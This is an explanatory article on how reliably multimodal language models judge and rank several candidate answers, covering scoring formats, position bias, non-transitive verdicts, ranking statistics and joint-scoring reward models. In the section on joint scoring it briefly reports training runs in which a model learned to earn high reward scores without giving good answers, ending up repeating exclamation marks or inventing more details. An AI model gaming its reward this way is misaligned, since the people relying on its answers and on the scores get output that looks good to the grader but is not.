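# Reliability of multimodal language models as judges of N-way comparisons

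## What it means for a multimodal model to judge several candidates

A multimodal language model takes images or video as well as text as input. Researchers and developers now use such models as judges by giving them a task and several attempts at it, called candidates, and asking which is best. A candidate can be an image, a written answer about a photograph, or the record of what a software agent did on a computer. An N-way comparison is a choice or ranking among N candidates for the same task, usually with N above two.

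*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which four models see an image of a magazine and are asked what year appears at the top. All four say 2014. Answer A gives only the year. Answer B adds that it is in large, bold letters. Answer C quotes the Italian line that contains the year, with dates running from 9 May to 10 June, and describes where the line sits. Answer D quotes and translates the same line but gives the closing date as 1 June.

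Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4V then judged the answers. Both ranked C first, but Gemini ordered the rest D, B, A, while GPT-4V ordered them B, A, D. GPT-4V ranked D last even though its written analysis described the wrong date in D as a minor error. Gemini missed the error and credited D with mentioning that the event took place in Milan and who organised it, though D's printed answer contains neither detail. GPT-4V had itself written C, and Gemini had written D.

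### What goes in and what comes out

In the magazine case, the judge receives the user's question, the image, the four labelled answers, a list of criteria and a required output format. The criteria are relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, creativity and level of detail, and the judge must ignore length and the assistants' names. Other prompts put more weight on the image. The one in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) includes "visual faithfulness", which means that the image must support every factual claim and that the judge should mark down answers that rely on general knowledge when the question requires looking at the image. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a single criterion per question, such as sharpness or completeness of shape, and gives the judge one composite picture of two to four lettered image crops.

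Some judges also get a reference, such as a correct answer or the original picture that an edited image should preserve, which can greatly affect their accuracy. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 compared text-only answers to ten maths questions, each in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one.

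A judge may output a letter marking its choice, a full ranking, a score for each candidate, or any of these with a written rationale. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests multimodal judges in several languages, asks for a rationale along with the choice because earlier work found that doing so improves the judge's performance. A reward model, which is trained on preferences to give scores, may return only numbers.

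Ordinary software then has to read the reply, and this step alone can determine the verdict. *ReGE* (2026) prompts the model to choose which of several agents' attempts is most likely to be fully correct and to reply with only its identifier. The prompt doesn't mention images. The program tries up to eight times to get a readable identifier, and if every try fails, it selects the first attempt on the list. Vu and colleagues instead count an unreadable reply as wrong. In the 2024 benchmark, the model CogVLM could not produce a full ranking and returned only its top choice.

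Designers can also vary how many candidates the judge sees at once. In separate scoring, it sees one candidate at a time and scores each one. In pairwise comparison, it sees two and picks the better one. In joint judging, it sees all N in one input, as in the magazine case.

### From human raters to models

People originally judged open-ended answers, but they are slow and expensive. In 2023, when chatbots had begun to produce long free-form replies, Zheng and colleagues argued for replacing human judges with strong language models, which could grade thousands of answers quickly and explain each grade. No simple program could grade such replies, and the older automatic measures, which count overlapping words with a reference text, did not work where no reference existed. In their tests, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one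 another. These judges read only text. Zheng and colleagues also found several faults in them, including position bias, a tendency to favour candidates shown in a particular place.

Chen and colleagues applied the idea to images the following year. They collected 4,414 pairs of images and instructions from 14 datasets, including charts, mathematics, web pages and photographs, and gathered about 17,000 answers from six models. Eleven multimodal models then judged the answers in three formats: a score from 1 to 5, a choice between two answers with ties allowed, and a "batch" ranking of several answers with no ties. Six of the paper's authors supplied the human verdicts. The models' verdicts were much closer to the human ones on pairs than on scores or rankings. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) still evaluates judges on these three formats.

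Most later benchmarks for multimodal reward models tested only pairs. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, built two with explicit N-way rankings, one for images and one for video. For the video benchmark, ranking the answers of 19 models to some 500 questions took 1,116 crowdworkers and about 94,000 pairwise verdicts. The verdicts contained cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the researchers had to remove about 22% of the links in the combined graph of preferences to get a consistent order. A human ranking of many candidates therefore depends partly on how it was constructed, so a judge's failure to match it may not be an error.

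### Where the verdicts are used

Leaderboards were the first setting in which models judged several candidates. In June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed a score from GPT-4 next to a rating computed from 42,000 human votes. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a later test in which GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 500 hard prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. Both used text-only judging, but the practice spread to multimodal models. Yang and colleagues report results on three benchmarks in which GPT-4 scores answers to open-ended questions about images. Leaderboards of this kind combine many smaller judgments into an N-way order.

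A second use is best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N candidates and keeps the one the judge prefers. The gain depends on the judge, because a good candidate helps only if the judge picks it. *ReasoningBank* (2025) applies the method to agents, using the same language model to drive the agent and to judge its attempts. The model receives the records of all N attempts at once and returns the number of the one it considers best, with a written analysis.

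Computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by clicking and typing, suit multimodal judges because their records consist largely of screenshots. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) run an agent ten times on the same task. For every action, a model compares the screenshots before and after and writes down what changed. The judge reads the ten resulting narratives, along with each attempt's first and last screenshots, and picks the best attempt by answering one multiple-choice question. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, this raised the success rate of an agent built on GPT-5 from 62.6% to 69.9%. The judging call cost about $0.03 per task, compared with $0.72 for a single attempt. *ReGE* instead gives the winning attempt to another agent as an example to follow and check.

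Judges also affect how other models are trained. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) notes that a judge that ranks answers accurately can produce preference data for training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses a judge's scores more directly. A model writes several answers to one prompt, and training pushes it towards those that score above the group's average, so it can also learn from errors in the scores. Yang and colleagues trained a model this way with four answers per prompt and a reward model as the judge. In one of their comparison runs, with a reward model that scored each answer separately, the trained model ended up repeating exclamation marks whatever the input.

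The newest of these uses is in computer vision research. Papers in that field usually show a new method's output beside those of competing methods and state which is best on some criterion. CVPR, one of the main conferences, grew from 1,660 papers in 2021 to 2,871 in 2025, too many for people to check such claims carefully. Vu and colleagues turned published comparisons into 309 blind questions to test whether multimodal judges could check them. The candidates include depth maps, 3D meshes and edited photographs.

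### Three properties of a reliable judge

"Reliable" can mean that a judge's verdicts match people's, that it gives the same verdict each time it sees the same candidates, or that its verdicts are based on the right evidence. A judge can have any one of these properties without the others.

Agreement is the share of cases in which the verdict matches a reference. The usual measure for N-way comparisons is best-of-N accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge's first choice matches the reference first choice. The reference is normally human preference, but not always. Vu and colleagues use the winner claimed in each paper, which is nearly always that paper's own method. OSWorld uses scripts that check whether the task was done, and these scripts make mistakes. On tasks where the choice mattered, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that their judge chose a successful attempt 78.4% of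 the time according to the scripts, and 92.8% after people had reviewed the disagreements. The reviewers looked only at cases the judge had apparently got wrong, so their review could only raise the figure.

A judge can be inconsistent in two ways. It may give a different verdict when it receives exactly the same input again, which Chen and colleagues tested by repeating each judgment six times. It may also give a different verdict when the same candidates appear in another order, and order consistency is how often the verdict stays the same.

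A judge can be consistent without being accurate. One that always picks the longest of four answers will choose the same answer in all 24 possible orders, even when that answer is wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's order consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they declined to adopt the change by default, partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

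The evidence behind a verdict is the hardest of the three to observe. Vu and colleagues test it by replacing the images with blank tiles and, separately, by deleting the criterion from the question. If the verdicts barely change, the judge was not using what they removed. They also tried a program that ignores the question and picks the crop it rates highest for general quality. It chose their winner 41.7% of the time, against 32.2% for random guessing, and moving the crops should not change its choice. A judge can therefore beat chance and choose consistently without using the criterion. The written rationale is only a partial check, as Gemini's praise for details missing from answer D suggests.

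### Chance level, Kendall's tau and Cohen's kappa

The chance level is the accuracy of random guessing. For a single pick among N candidates, it is 1/N, or 50% for two candidates, 25% for four and 10% for ten. A judge that is right half the time is no better than guessing on pairs, but twice as accurate as guessing on sets of four. If a test mixes set sizes, its chance level is the average across its questions. For a test with five two-option questions and five four-option questions, that is (5 × 50% + 5 × 25%) / 10 = 37.5%. The 32.2% chance level in *VisionQ* is the same kind of average, over questions with two, three and four options.

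The 1/N rule assumes one right answer. If six of an agent's ten attempts succeed, a random pick succeeds 60% of the time. On OSWorld, the overall success rate was 62.6% for an average attempt and 69.9% for the judge's pick. If the average comes from the same ten attempts, these rates imply that random choice would have scored about 62% on the tasks where the judge scored 78.4%. The judge clearly helps, but its margin over random choice on those tasks is about 16 points, compared with about 68 if chance were 10%.

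Kendall's tau compares two whole rankings. It is the number of candidate pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to -1 for reversed ones. In the magazine case, four answers make six pairs. Gemini and GPT-4V both rank C first, but they agree on only four pairs (C over A, C over B, C over D, and B over A) and disagree on two (B against D, and A against D), so tau is (4 - 2) / 6, or 0.33.

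Tau and best-of-N accuracy can rank the same judges differently. On the video benchmark of Yang and colleagues, their own reward model has a higher best-of-4 accuracy than the open model Qwen3-VL-32B (50.7% against 49.9%) but a lower tau (0.550 against 0.592). Best-of-4 accuracy is the more relevant measure when only the winner matters, and tau when the full order does. Chen and colleagues score rankings by normalised edit distance, where lower is better. Turning C, D, B, A into C, B, A, D takes two edits, deleting D and reinserting it at the end, so the distance over four places is 0.5.

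Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula is (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement), and 1 means perfect agreement. If two raters each choose A and B equally often, they will agree on 50% of cases by chance, so an observed agreement of 70% gives a kappa of 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. In the human study for *VisionQ*, two raters picked the same crop on 70.5% of the questions that both felt able to answer. With up to four options, chance agreement is only about 28%, so kappa is 0.59.

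Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. If two raters each mark 90% of replies as harmless, at random and without reading them, they will agree on 82% of replies (81% harmless and 1% harmful), but their kappa will be zero.

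## Scoring one by one, comparing pairs, or judging all at once

A judge can rank N candidates by scoring each one separately, comparing them in pairs, or judging them all at once. Separate scoring takes N calls. Comparing every pair takes N(N-1)/2 calls, or twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders, a common guard against position bias. Joint judging takes one call.

Counting calls understates the difference for multimodal judges, because every call processes the image or video again. The token counts below assume a video of 12,000 tokens (the units in which a model reads its input) and answers of 200 tokens each.

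| Route | Calls, N = 4 | Calls, N = 8 | Tokens read, N = 4 | Tokens read, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring | 4 | 8 | 48,800 | 97,600 |
| All pairs, one order | 6 | 28 | 74,400 | 347,200 |
| All pairs, both orders | 12 | 56 | 148,800 | 694,400 |
| Joint judging | 1 | 1 | 12,800 | 13,600 |

Systems often compare only some of the pairs. A knockout tournament needs N-1 matches. Leaderboards often compare every model with one fixed baseline and rank them by win rate, which also takes N-1 matches per prompt. Both shortcuts assume that the judge's verdicts fit a single order, but the verdicts often do not.

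### Separate scores, ties and compressed scales

In separate scoring, the judge rates each candidate on its own using a fixed scale, and software then sorts the scores. A candidate's score cannot depend on where the others appear, and the resulting ranking cannot contradict itself. But the scores are coarse. Eight candidates on a five-point scale must include at least one tie, and many judges use only part of the scale. In 2024 tests by Chen and colleagues, Gemini gave most answers about 4 out of 5 and seldom gave a 1 or 2. LLaVA and CogVLM scored similarly, while GPT-4V spread its scores more evenly. Chen and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few negative judgments.

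A judge's scores can also conflict with its own pairwise verdicts. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured this on text-only answers scored on a five-point scale. It counted a conflict when the lower-scored answer won or tied the direct comparison, or when two answers had equal scores but the judge preferred one of them. Scores and comparisons conflicted on 28.0% of pairs for GPT-4o and 23.3% for the open model Llama-3.1-70B.

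Scores and pairwise verdicts conflict more when the candidates are similar. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on text-only judging tasks, with six answers to each of 650 questions. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores matched its pairwise verdicts 68.5% of the time. When one model had written all six, as is usually the case in best-of-N selection, the match fell to 32.5%. GPT-5-Chat's match rate fell from 77.7% to 41.5%. With three possible outcomes (win, loss or tie), random guessing would match about a third of the time. Ties probably explain part of the drop, since similar answers easily receive the same score.

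One remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, instead of using the score it prints. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it prints one. Suppose it gives answer A a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and answer B a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. It prints a 4 for both answers, but their weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

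Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared using a judge's most likely score with using the average of its score distribution. They tested both on RewardBench, a text-only benchmark of answer pairs with known winners. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the averages picked the right answer in 72% of those ties. Using averages raised overall accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. A tie earned half a point, so breaking the ties accounts for nearly all of that gain. A finer scale alone did not reduce ties, as the most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs on a 99-point scale.

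Asking for an explanation first can cancel the benefit of averaging, because the judge then puts nearly all its probability on one score. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, average scores were right on 79.3% of pairs without an explanation and 72.7% with one. Wang, Song and colleagues combined averaging with a 100-point scale, which cut GPT-4o's conflicts between scores and comparisons from 28.0% to 22.6%. Coarse scales therefore explain only some of these conflicts.

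### Pairwise verdicts and the Bradley-Terry model

After each pairwise comparison, the program usually swaps the two candidates and asks the judge again. If the verdicts disagree, it may record a tie or average the judge's probabilities over both orders. The simplest way to combine the results is to count wins, as Yang and colleagues did when they tested prompted judges on sets of four answers.

Whether comparing pairs works better than scoring answers separately depends on the judge. In text-only tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o reached 90.5% on RewardBench when it picked the better of two answers and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate scores, at 79.3% against 74.2% for pairs. The researchers think a judge has to be fairly strong to make use of the second answer.

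Counting wins is unfair when some candidates have faced harder opponents than others. The usual alternative is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each candidate i a strength β_i and sets the probability that i beats j to

P(i beats j) = exp(β_i) / (exp(β_i) + exp(β_j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(β_j - β_i)).

The chance that one candidate beats another depends only on the difference in their strengths. Equal candidates each win half the time, and a candidate whose strength is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning. Software finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely by maximising the sum of W_ij × log P(i beats j) over all ordered pairs, where W_ij is the number of times i beat j. Wins can be fractional, so if the judge gives A a 70% chance of beating B, the verdict can count as 0.7 of a win for A and 0.3 for B.

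The model gives each candidate a single strength, so the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. It therefore cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. If A beats B 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats C 60% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time.

### How a cycle changes the winner

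Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In a knockout that starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. Whichever pair meets first, the candidate that sits out the first match wins the knockout, so the schedule alone decides the result.

A fixed baseline has the same problem when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. With A as the baseline, the order is C, A, B; with B, it is A, B, C; and with C, it is B, C, A. Running all three matches does not settle the ranking either, because each candidate has one win and one loss, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same strength.

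Verdicts are transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, with matching rules for ties. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for violations in text-only judges, using 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that compares each model with a fixed baseline. For each instruction, the judge compared three models' answers in pairs, in both orders, and the researchers averaged its probabilities. An average between 47.5% and 52.5% counted as a tie.

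GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on which three models it compared. The rate was highest when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, had a rate of 20.9% to 22.9%.

Most of these violations involve ties, and few are full cycles. For example, A may tie with B and B with C while A beats C. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. When the researchers stopped treating near-even averages as ties, the violation rates fell below 3% for both judges.

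Wang, Song and colleagues also traced most violations to ties. GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts contained at least one violation in 11.7% of sets of four text answers and 24.3% of sets of five. Part of this increase occurs because larger sets contain more groups of three, which creates more chances for a violation even if the judge is no worse on any one group. A set of four contains four such groups, a set of five contains ten, and a set of eight contains 56.

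Newer models still give contradictory verdicts, but mostly because of presentation order. For each question, Feng and colleagues had each judge compare six answers in pairs, showing all 15 pairs in both orders. They then counted the fewest of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. When a single model had written all six answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed 4.1 changes on average and GPT-5-Chat's needed 6.7. But swapping the answers changed Gemini's verdict on 25.0% of pairs, or 3.75 out of 15, and each of those pairs needs at least one change. That leaves only about 0.3 changes per question for contradictions between different pairs, and under 0.2 for GPT-5-Chat.

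The researchers gave 20 graduate students the same test on a sample of questions. On the harder sets, the students' verdicts needed 6.5 changes, at least 5.0 of them due to disagreements between the two orders. Different students judged the two orders, so the figure includes disagreement between people as well as inconsistency within one person.

Small departures from transitivity can still change the rankings on a leaderboard. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model once as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in every list, and an average of 61% kept the same rank between any two lists. The rankings changed even though the win rates, averaged over all instructions, contained no cycle. For example, GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. From these rates, the Bradley-Terry model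 would predict that GPT-4-Turbo wins 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, but the observed rate was 72%. The two GPT models therefore tie when compared directly, but GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline.

### Attempts to make pairwise verdicts more consistent

Showing each pair in both orders helps strong judges. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it cut GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% compared with using a single random order. But it slightly increased them for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose verdicts depended so heavily on position that averaging the two orders mostly produced ties.

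Changing the prompt helped less. When GPT-4-Turbo compared three similar models, its verdicts were non-transitive for 68 of the 805 instructions. Giving it a checklist of yes-or-no questions written for each instruction lowered the count to 64. Asking it to reason step by step raised the count to 153, although its verdicts depended less on answer order. The count probably rose because reasoning pushes the judge's probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so when the two orders disagree, their average is almost exactly 50%, which counts as a tie. Adding both the checklist and an explicit tie option to the reasoning prompt raised the count to 193.

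Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from pair to pair, perhaps comparing A and B on accuracy but B and C on style. They had the judge write one rubric per question and apply it to all 15 pairs. Order-dependent verdicts fell by 16.1%, and the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. Shifting criteria seem to cause some of the inconsistency, but most of it remained.

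Using the judge's probabilities had a larger effect. Wang, Song and colleagues summed the probability of each outcome (win, loss or tie) over both orders and chose the most probable one, instead of declaring a tie whenever the two printed verdicts differed. For GPT-4o, the share of sets with violations fell from 11.7% to 2.8% for sets of four and from 24.3% to 6.0% for sets of five. Accuracy against human-checked labels improved much less, from 78.7% to 81.5%. Much of the fall in violations probably comes from fewer ties, so it overstates how much the judge improved.

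*ELSPR* (2025) instead targets the judge's training data, and proposes filtering out preferences that are not transitive.

For leaderboards, Xu and colleagues replaced the fixed baseline with a round-robin, in which every model is compared with every other, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. They compared the ranking of 20 models with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. After a correction for answer length, Kendall's tau rose from 0.821 with the fixed baseline to 0.863. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so about 13 pairs were ordered differently from the human ranking, instead of 17.

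A full round-robin requires many comparisons, so they also tested a tournament in which a new model is compared first with a random opponent and then with those closest to its current estimated strength. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes about five opponents this way, and the rankings agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the round-robin's did. Both methods average over hundreds of instructions, but a system that picks the best of eight answers to a single question has only one set of verdicts, so a cycle among the top candidates can change which answer the user receives.

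### Recovering a ranking from contradictory pairs

Suppose ten people compare each pair of three answers. A beats B by 8 votes to 2, B beats C by 7 to 3, and C beats A by 6 to 4. The majorities form a cycle, but they differ in size, and a ranking method can use those differences.

One method treats the results as a graph with an arrow from each winner to each loser, and deletes arrows until no loop remains. Deleting the arrow with the smallest majority, from C to A, leaves A over B and B over C. Topological sorting then builds the ranking by repeatedly taking a candidate that no remaining candidate beats. Yang and colleagues made their human video rankings this way, using a greedy procedure that deletes one arrow at a time without searching for the best overall combination. Deletion can leave two candidates with no path between them, and the sort then has to order them arbitrarily.

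Another method considers every possible order and picks the one that contradicts the fewest votes. In the example, the order A, B, C contradicts 2 votes on the first pair, 3 on the second and 6 on the third, for a total of 11. The other five orders each contradict between 13 and 19 votes, so the method picks A, B, C. Eight candidates have 40,320 possible orders, which a computer can easily check, but twenty have about 2.4 quintillion, so large sets need a faster method. Feng and colleagues use the same idea when they count the fewest verdicts that would have to change.

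Both methods rank the candidates A, B, C here, but the Bradley-Terry model puts A first and ties B and C. When every pair is compared equally often, the model ranks candidates by total wins, and A has 12 while B and C have nine each. If the three majorities were equal, any method would need an arbitrary rule to pick a winner, because the votes would favour none of the candidates.

### Joint judging with a prompt

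A judge that sees all the candidates at once returns a single choice or a full ranking, so its output cannot contain a cycle. Any inconsistency shows up as a different answer when the candidates appear in another order.

Weak models may not actually compare the answers. When Chen and colleagues included the sequence ABCD in the ranking prompt, LLaVA copied it in 88.2% of its replies, although adding more examples reduced the copying. Judges also misdescribed images or answers more often when ranking a batch than when scoring answers one by one or comparing pairs. Over six repeated runs, GPT-4V gave the same result more than half the time for only 41.8% of rankings, compared with 67.5% of pairs. Some of that gap is expected because four answers can be ranked in 24 ways, while a pair has only three outcomes.

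Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o ranked answers more accurately when it wrote the list directly than when it compared the answers in pairs first. This held on all three text-only datasets they tested, with six or seven answers per question. On MT-Bench, for example, the direct list put 86.8% of answer pairs in the right order, compared with 83.7% for a list written after the pairwise verdicts. But the direct list was the most sensitive to the order in which the answers were presented.

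Yang and colleagues had multimodal models pick the best of four answers to each of 240 questions about images, once by counting wins over six pairwise calls and once with a single joint prompt.

| Judge | Six pairwise calls | One joint call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.8% | 67.5% |
| InternVL3-78B | 65.0% | 52.1% |
| R1-Reward | 58.8% | 40.0% |

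For GPT-5 and Claude, the two methods differ by a single question, so the five extra calls had no real benefit. Results for the open models vary widely. R1-Reward, which lost the most with the joint prompt, is a reward model designed to compare two answers at a time. On video questions, the two methods were within three points of each other for every model except R1-Reward, which again did worse with the joint prompt. A developer using an open model needs to test both methods, because size is a poor guide to which will work better: InternVL3-78B is more than twice as large as Qwen3-VL-32B.

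### A reward model that scores all candidates in one pass

A prompted judge writes its verdict as text. The reward model that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2026 also reads all the candidates together, but it returns a number for each one instead. In a single pass, it processes a sequence containing the question, the image or video, and the N candidates, with a special marker between candidates. At the last token of each candidate, a small added network converts the model's internal state into a score, r_i, and the model picks the candidate with the highest score.

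Training uses sets of candidates in which the best one is known. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L = -log( exp(r_best) / sum of exp(r_i) ),

where the sum runs over all N candidates. The fraction is the probability that the scores assign to the correct winner. If all four candidates in a set have the same score, that probability is 25% and the loss is 1.39. If the best has a score of 2 and the others have 1, 0 and 0, the probability is 61% and the loss is 0.49. The loss depends only on how the best candidate scores relative to the rest, and the order among the losers does not matter.

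With two candidates, a winner w and a loser l, the fraction is exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)). This is the Bradley-Terry probability that w beats l, with scores in place of strengths. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_w) gives

L = -log( 1 / (1 + exp(r_l - r_w)) ),

which is the usual loss for training a reward model on pairs. The same model can therefore learn from pairs and from larger sets. About 35% of its 436,000 training examples had more than two candidates.

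The researchers also tried the Plackett-Luce loss, which covers the full ranking by predicting the best candidate, then the best of those left, and so on. Its average accuracy over six benchmarks was slightly lower than the first loss's (63.8% versus 64.8%), but the two were within one percentage point on both best-of-4 tests.

Two versions of the model were trained on the same 73,000 examples to measure the benefit of joint scoring. One scored all the candidates together, and the other scored each separately and used the pairwise loss. With Molmo2-4B as the base model, joint scoring reached a best-of-4 accuracy of 52.5% on images, against 41.2% for separate scoring, a difference of about 27 questions out of 240. On video, the figures were 47.1% and 37.6%.

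A second base model, Qwen3-VL-4B, gave mixed results. Joint scoring again did better on sets of four, by 58.8% to 49.6% on images and 47.5% to 40.6% on video. But separate scoring did better on three of the four benchmarks that contain only pairs, by two to four points. The advantage of joint scoring thus seems most dependable when there are several candidates. The experiment changed the input and the loss together, so it cannot show how much of the gain comes from including the other candidates in the input.

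Joint scoring is also faster, because the model reads the image or video only once. With four candidates, it was up to 3.9 times as fast as separate scoring on video and about twice as fast on images, where the answers make up more of the input. In a timing test on 30 videos, joint scoring took almost the same time per set as the number of candidates rose from 2 to 16, while the time for separate scoring grew in proportion. The researchers did not measure accuracy beyond four candidates, so it is unclear whether the choices remain good at 16.

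They then used both kinds of reward model to train Molmo2-4B with GRPO, which favours answers that score above their group's average. Joint scoring raised the model's win rate on WildVision, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, from 54.6% to 60.2%, and separate scoring raised it to 55.8%. On LLaVA-Bench, joint scoring raised the model's score from 92.4 to 97.0, while separate scoring lowered it to 91.6. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, so these results also depend on how reliable a model judge is.

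Separate scoring was also less stable. In two of its four training runs, the model learned to get high scores without giving good answers. One was the run that ended in exclamation marks, and in the other the rate of invented details rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. None of the four runs used the same learning rate and penalty for drifting from the original model as the joint run, so the instability may come partly from these settings.

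The joint model compares its candidates unequally because it uses causal attention, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. A candidate's score can therefore take into account only the candidates that precede it, so the model scores the first candidate on its own and can compare only the last with all the others. A prompted judge with causal attention avoids part of this problem because it writes its verdict after reading every candidate.

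Yang and colleagues shuffled the candidates during training so that the model would not learn to favour a particular position, but the model still scores the first candidate without any information about the later ones. Averaging scores over several orders would even out this difference, but each extra order needs another pass, and N passes over the whole set would take more computation than scoring the N candidates separately.

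## How often the judge's choice matches people's

Multimodal judges have improved a great deal since researchers first compared them with people, so the earliest figures are mainly of historical interest. In 2024, Chen and colleagues had models score 5,883 single answers, compare 8,256 pairs and rank 1,470 batches. The study's six human annotators worked independently and had to ignore an answer's length, its position and the name of the model that wrote it.

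GPT-4V came closest to the human verdicts in all three formats. In the table, correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. Repeat consistency is the share of items on which more than half of six identical runs gave the same verdict.

| Format | Measure of agreement | GPT-4V | Gemini | Repeat consistency, GPT-4V | Repeat consistency, Gemini |
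|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | Correlation | 0.490 | 0.304 | 0.611 | 0.054 |
| Pairs, with ties | Accuracy | 0.636 | 0.509 | 0.675 | 0.547 |
| Pairs, without ties | Accuracy | 0.773 | 0.615 | – | – |
| Batch rankings | Edit distance (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.432 | 0.418 | 0.338 |

These three measures use different units, so they are not enough on their own to conclude that the models judged pairs best. A second test used the same unit for all formats. Three people reviewed each verdict and said whether they agreed with it. They agreed with 79.3% of GPT-4V's pairwise verdicts, 69.9% of its scores and 62.1% of its rankings. This supports the conclusion, although a ranking of four answers also gives a reviewer more to disagree with than a choice between two.

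Longer reasoning made agreement worse when Chen and colleagues added three steps before the verdict for the judge to work through the image and the instruction. GPT-4V invented fewer details, but on the ten datasets in this test its accuracy on pairs without ties fell from 80.6% to 72.8%, and its score correlation from 0.557 to 0.299. Chen and colleagues suspect that a judge that misreads the figure in an early step carries the mistake into its verdict. A short rationale seems to be safer. In *Lost in Translation*, two Qwen3-VL models lost 2.2 and 4 points of accuracy when they had to choose without giving a reason.

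### What edit distance hides

Edit distance counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. It suits spelling better than rankings because it ignores how far a candidate has moved. Suppose people rank four answers A, B, C, D. Each ranking below is two edits from that order, so each has a normalised distance of 0.5.

| Judge's ranking | Two edits | Kendall's tau | Place given to the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
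| A, B, D, C | Swap C and D | 0.67 | First |
| B, A, C, D | Swap A and B | 0.67 | Second |
| B, C, D, A | Delete A, reinsert it at the end | 0 | Last |
| D, B, C, A | Swap A and D | -0.67 | Last |

The ranking B, C, D, A puts three pairs in the right order (B over C, B over D, C over D) and three in the wrong order, so its tau is zero. D, B, C, A gets only one pair right. A system that keeps the judge's first choice would deliver the best answer in the first case and the worst in the fourth.

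GPT-4V's average of 0.361 can therefore only be compared with guessing, not converted into a tau or a best-of-N accuracy. The average distance from the correct order across all 24 possible orders of four answers is 0.66, so GPT-4V did much better than chance, while the open model LLaVA-1.5-13b, at 0.597, did only slightly better than chance.

### Putting accuracies on one scale

Accuracies from tests with different numbers of candidates need a correction for chance too. If a is the accuracy and c the chance level, the rescaled accuracy is

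(a - c) / (1 - c).

Rescaled accuracy is 0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect judge, and negative for a judge that does worse than guessing. Its formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with the guessing rate in place of chance agreement between two raters. GPT-4V's accuracy of 77.3% on pairs becomes (0.773 - 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.55. A judge with the same rescaled accuracy on sets of four would pick the best answer 66% of the time.

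### Picking the best of four answers about images and video

The most direct recent evidence on N-way choices comes from MR²Bench, the image and video benchmarks that Yang and colleagues released in April 2026. The image benchmark uses 240 questions from people's conversations with a public chatbot, divided equally among ordinary questions about an image, visual reasoning and safety. Eight models answered each question, and people ranked all eight answers. The researchers then drew four of the eight at random and kept their human ranking, so a judge guessing at random would pick the answer people ranked highest 25% of the time.

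GPT-5 picked the human favourite 87.1% of the time (rescaled accuracy 0.83), Claude Sonnet 4.5 72.9% (0.64) and Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.2% (0.62). Claude's lead over Gemini is four questions and could easily be chance, but GPT-5 leads Claude by 34 questions.

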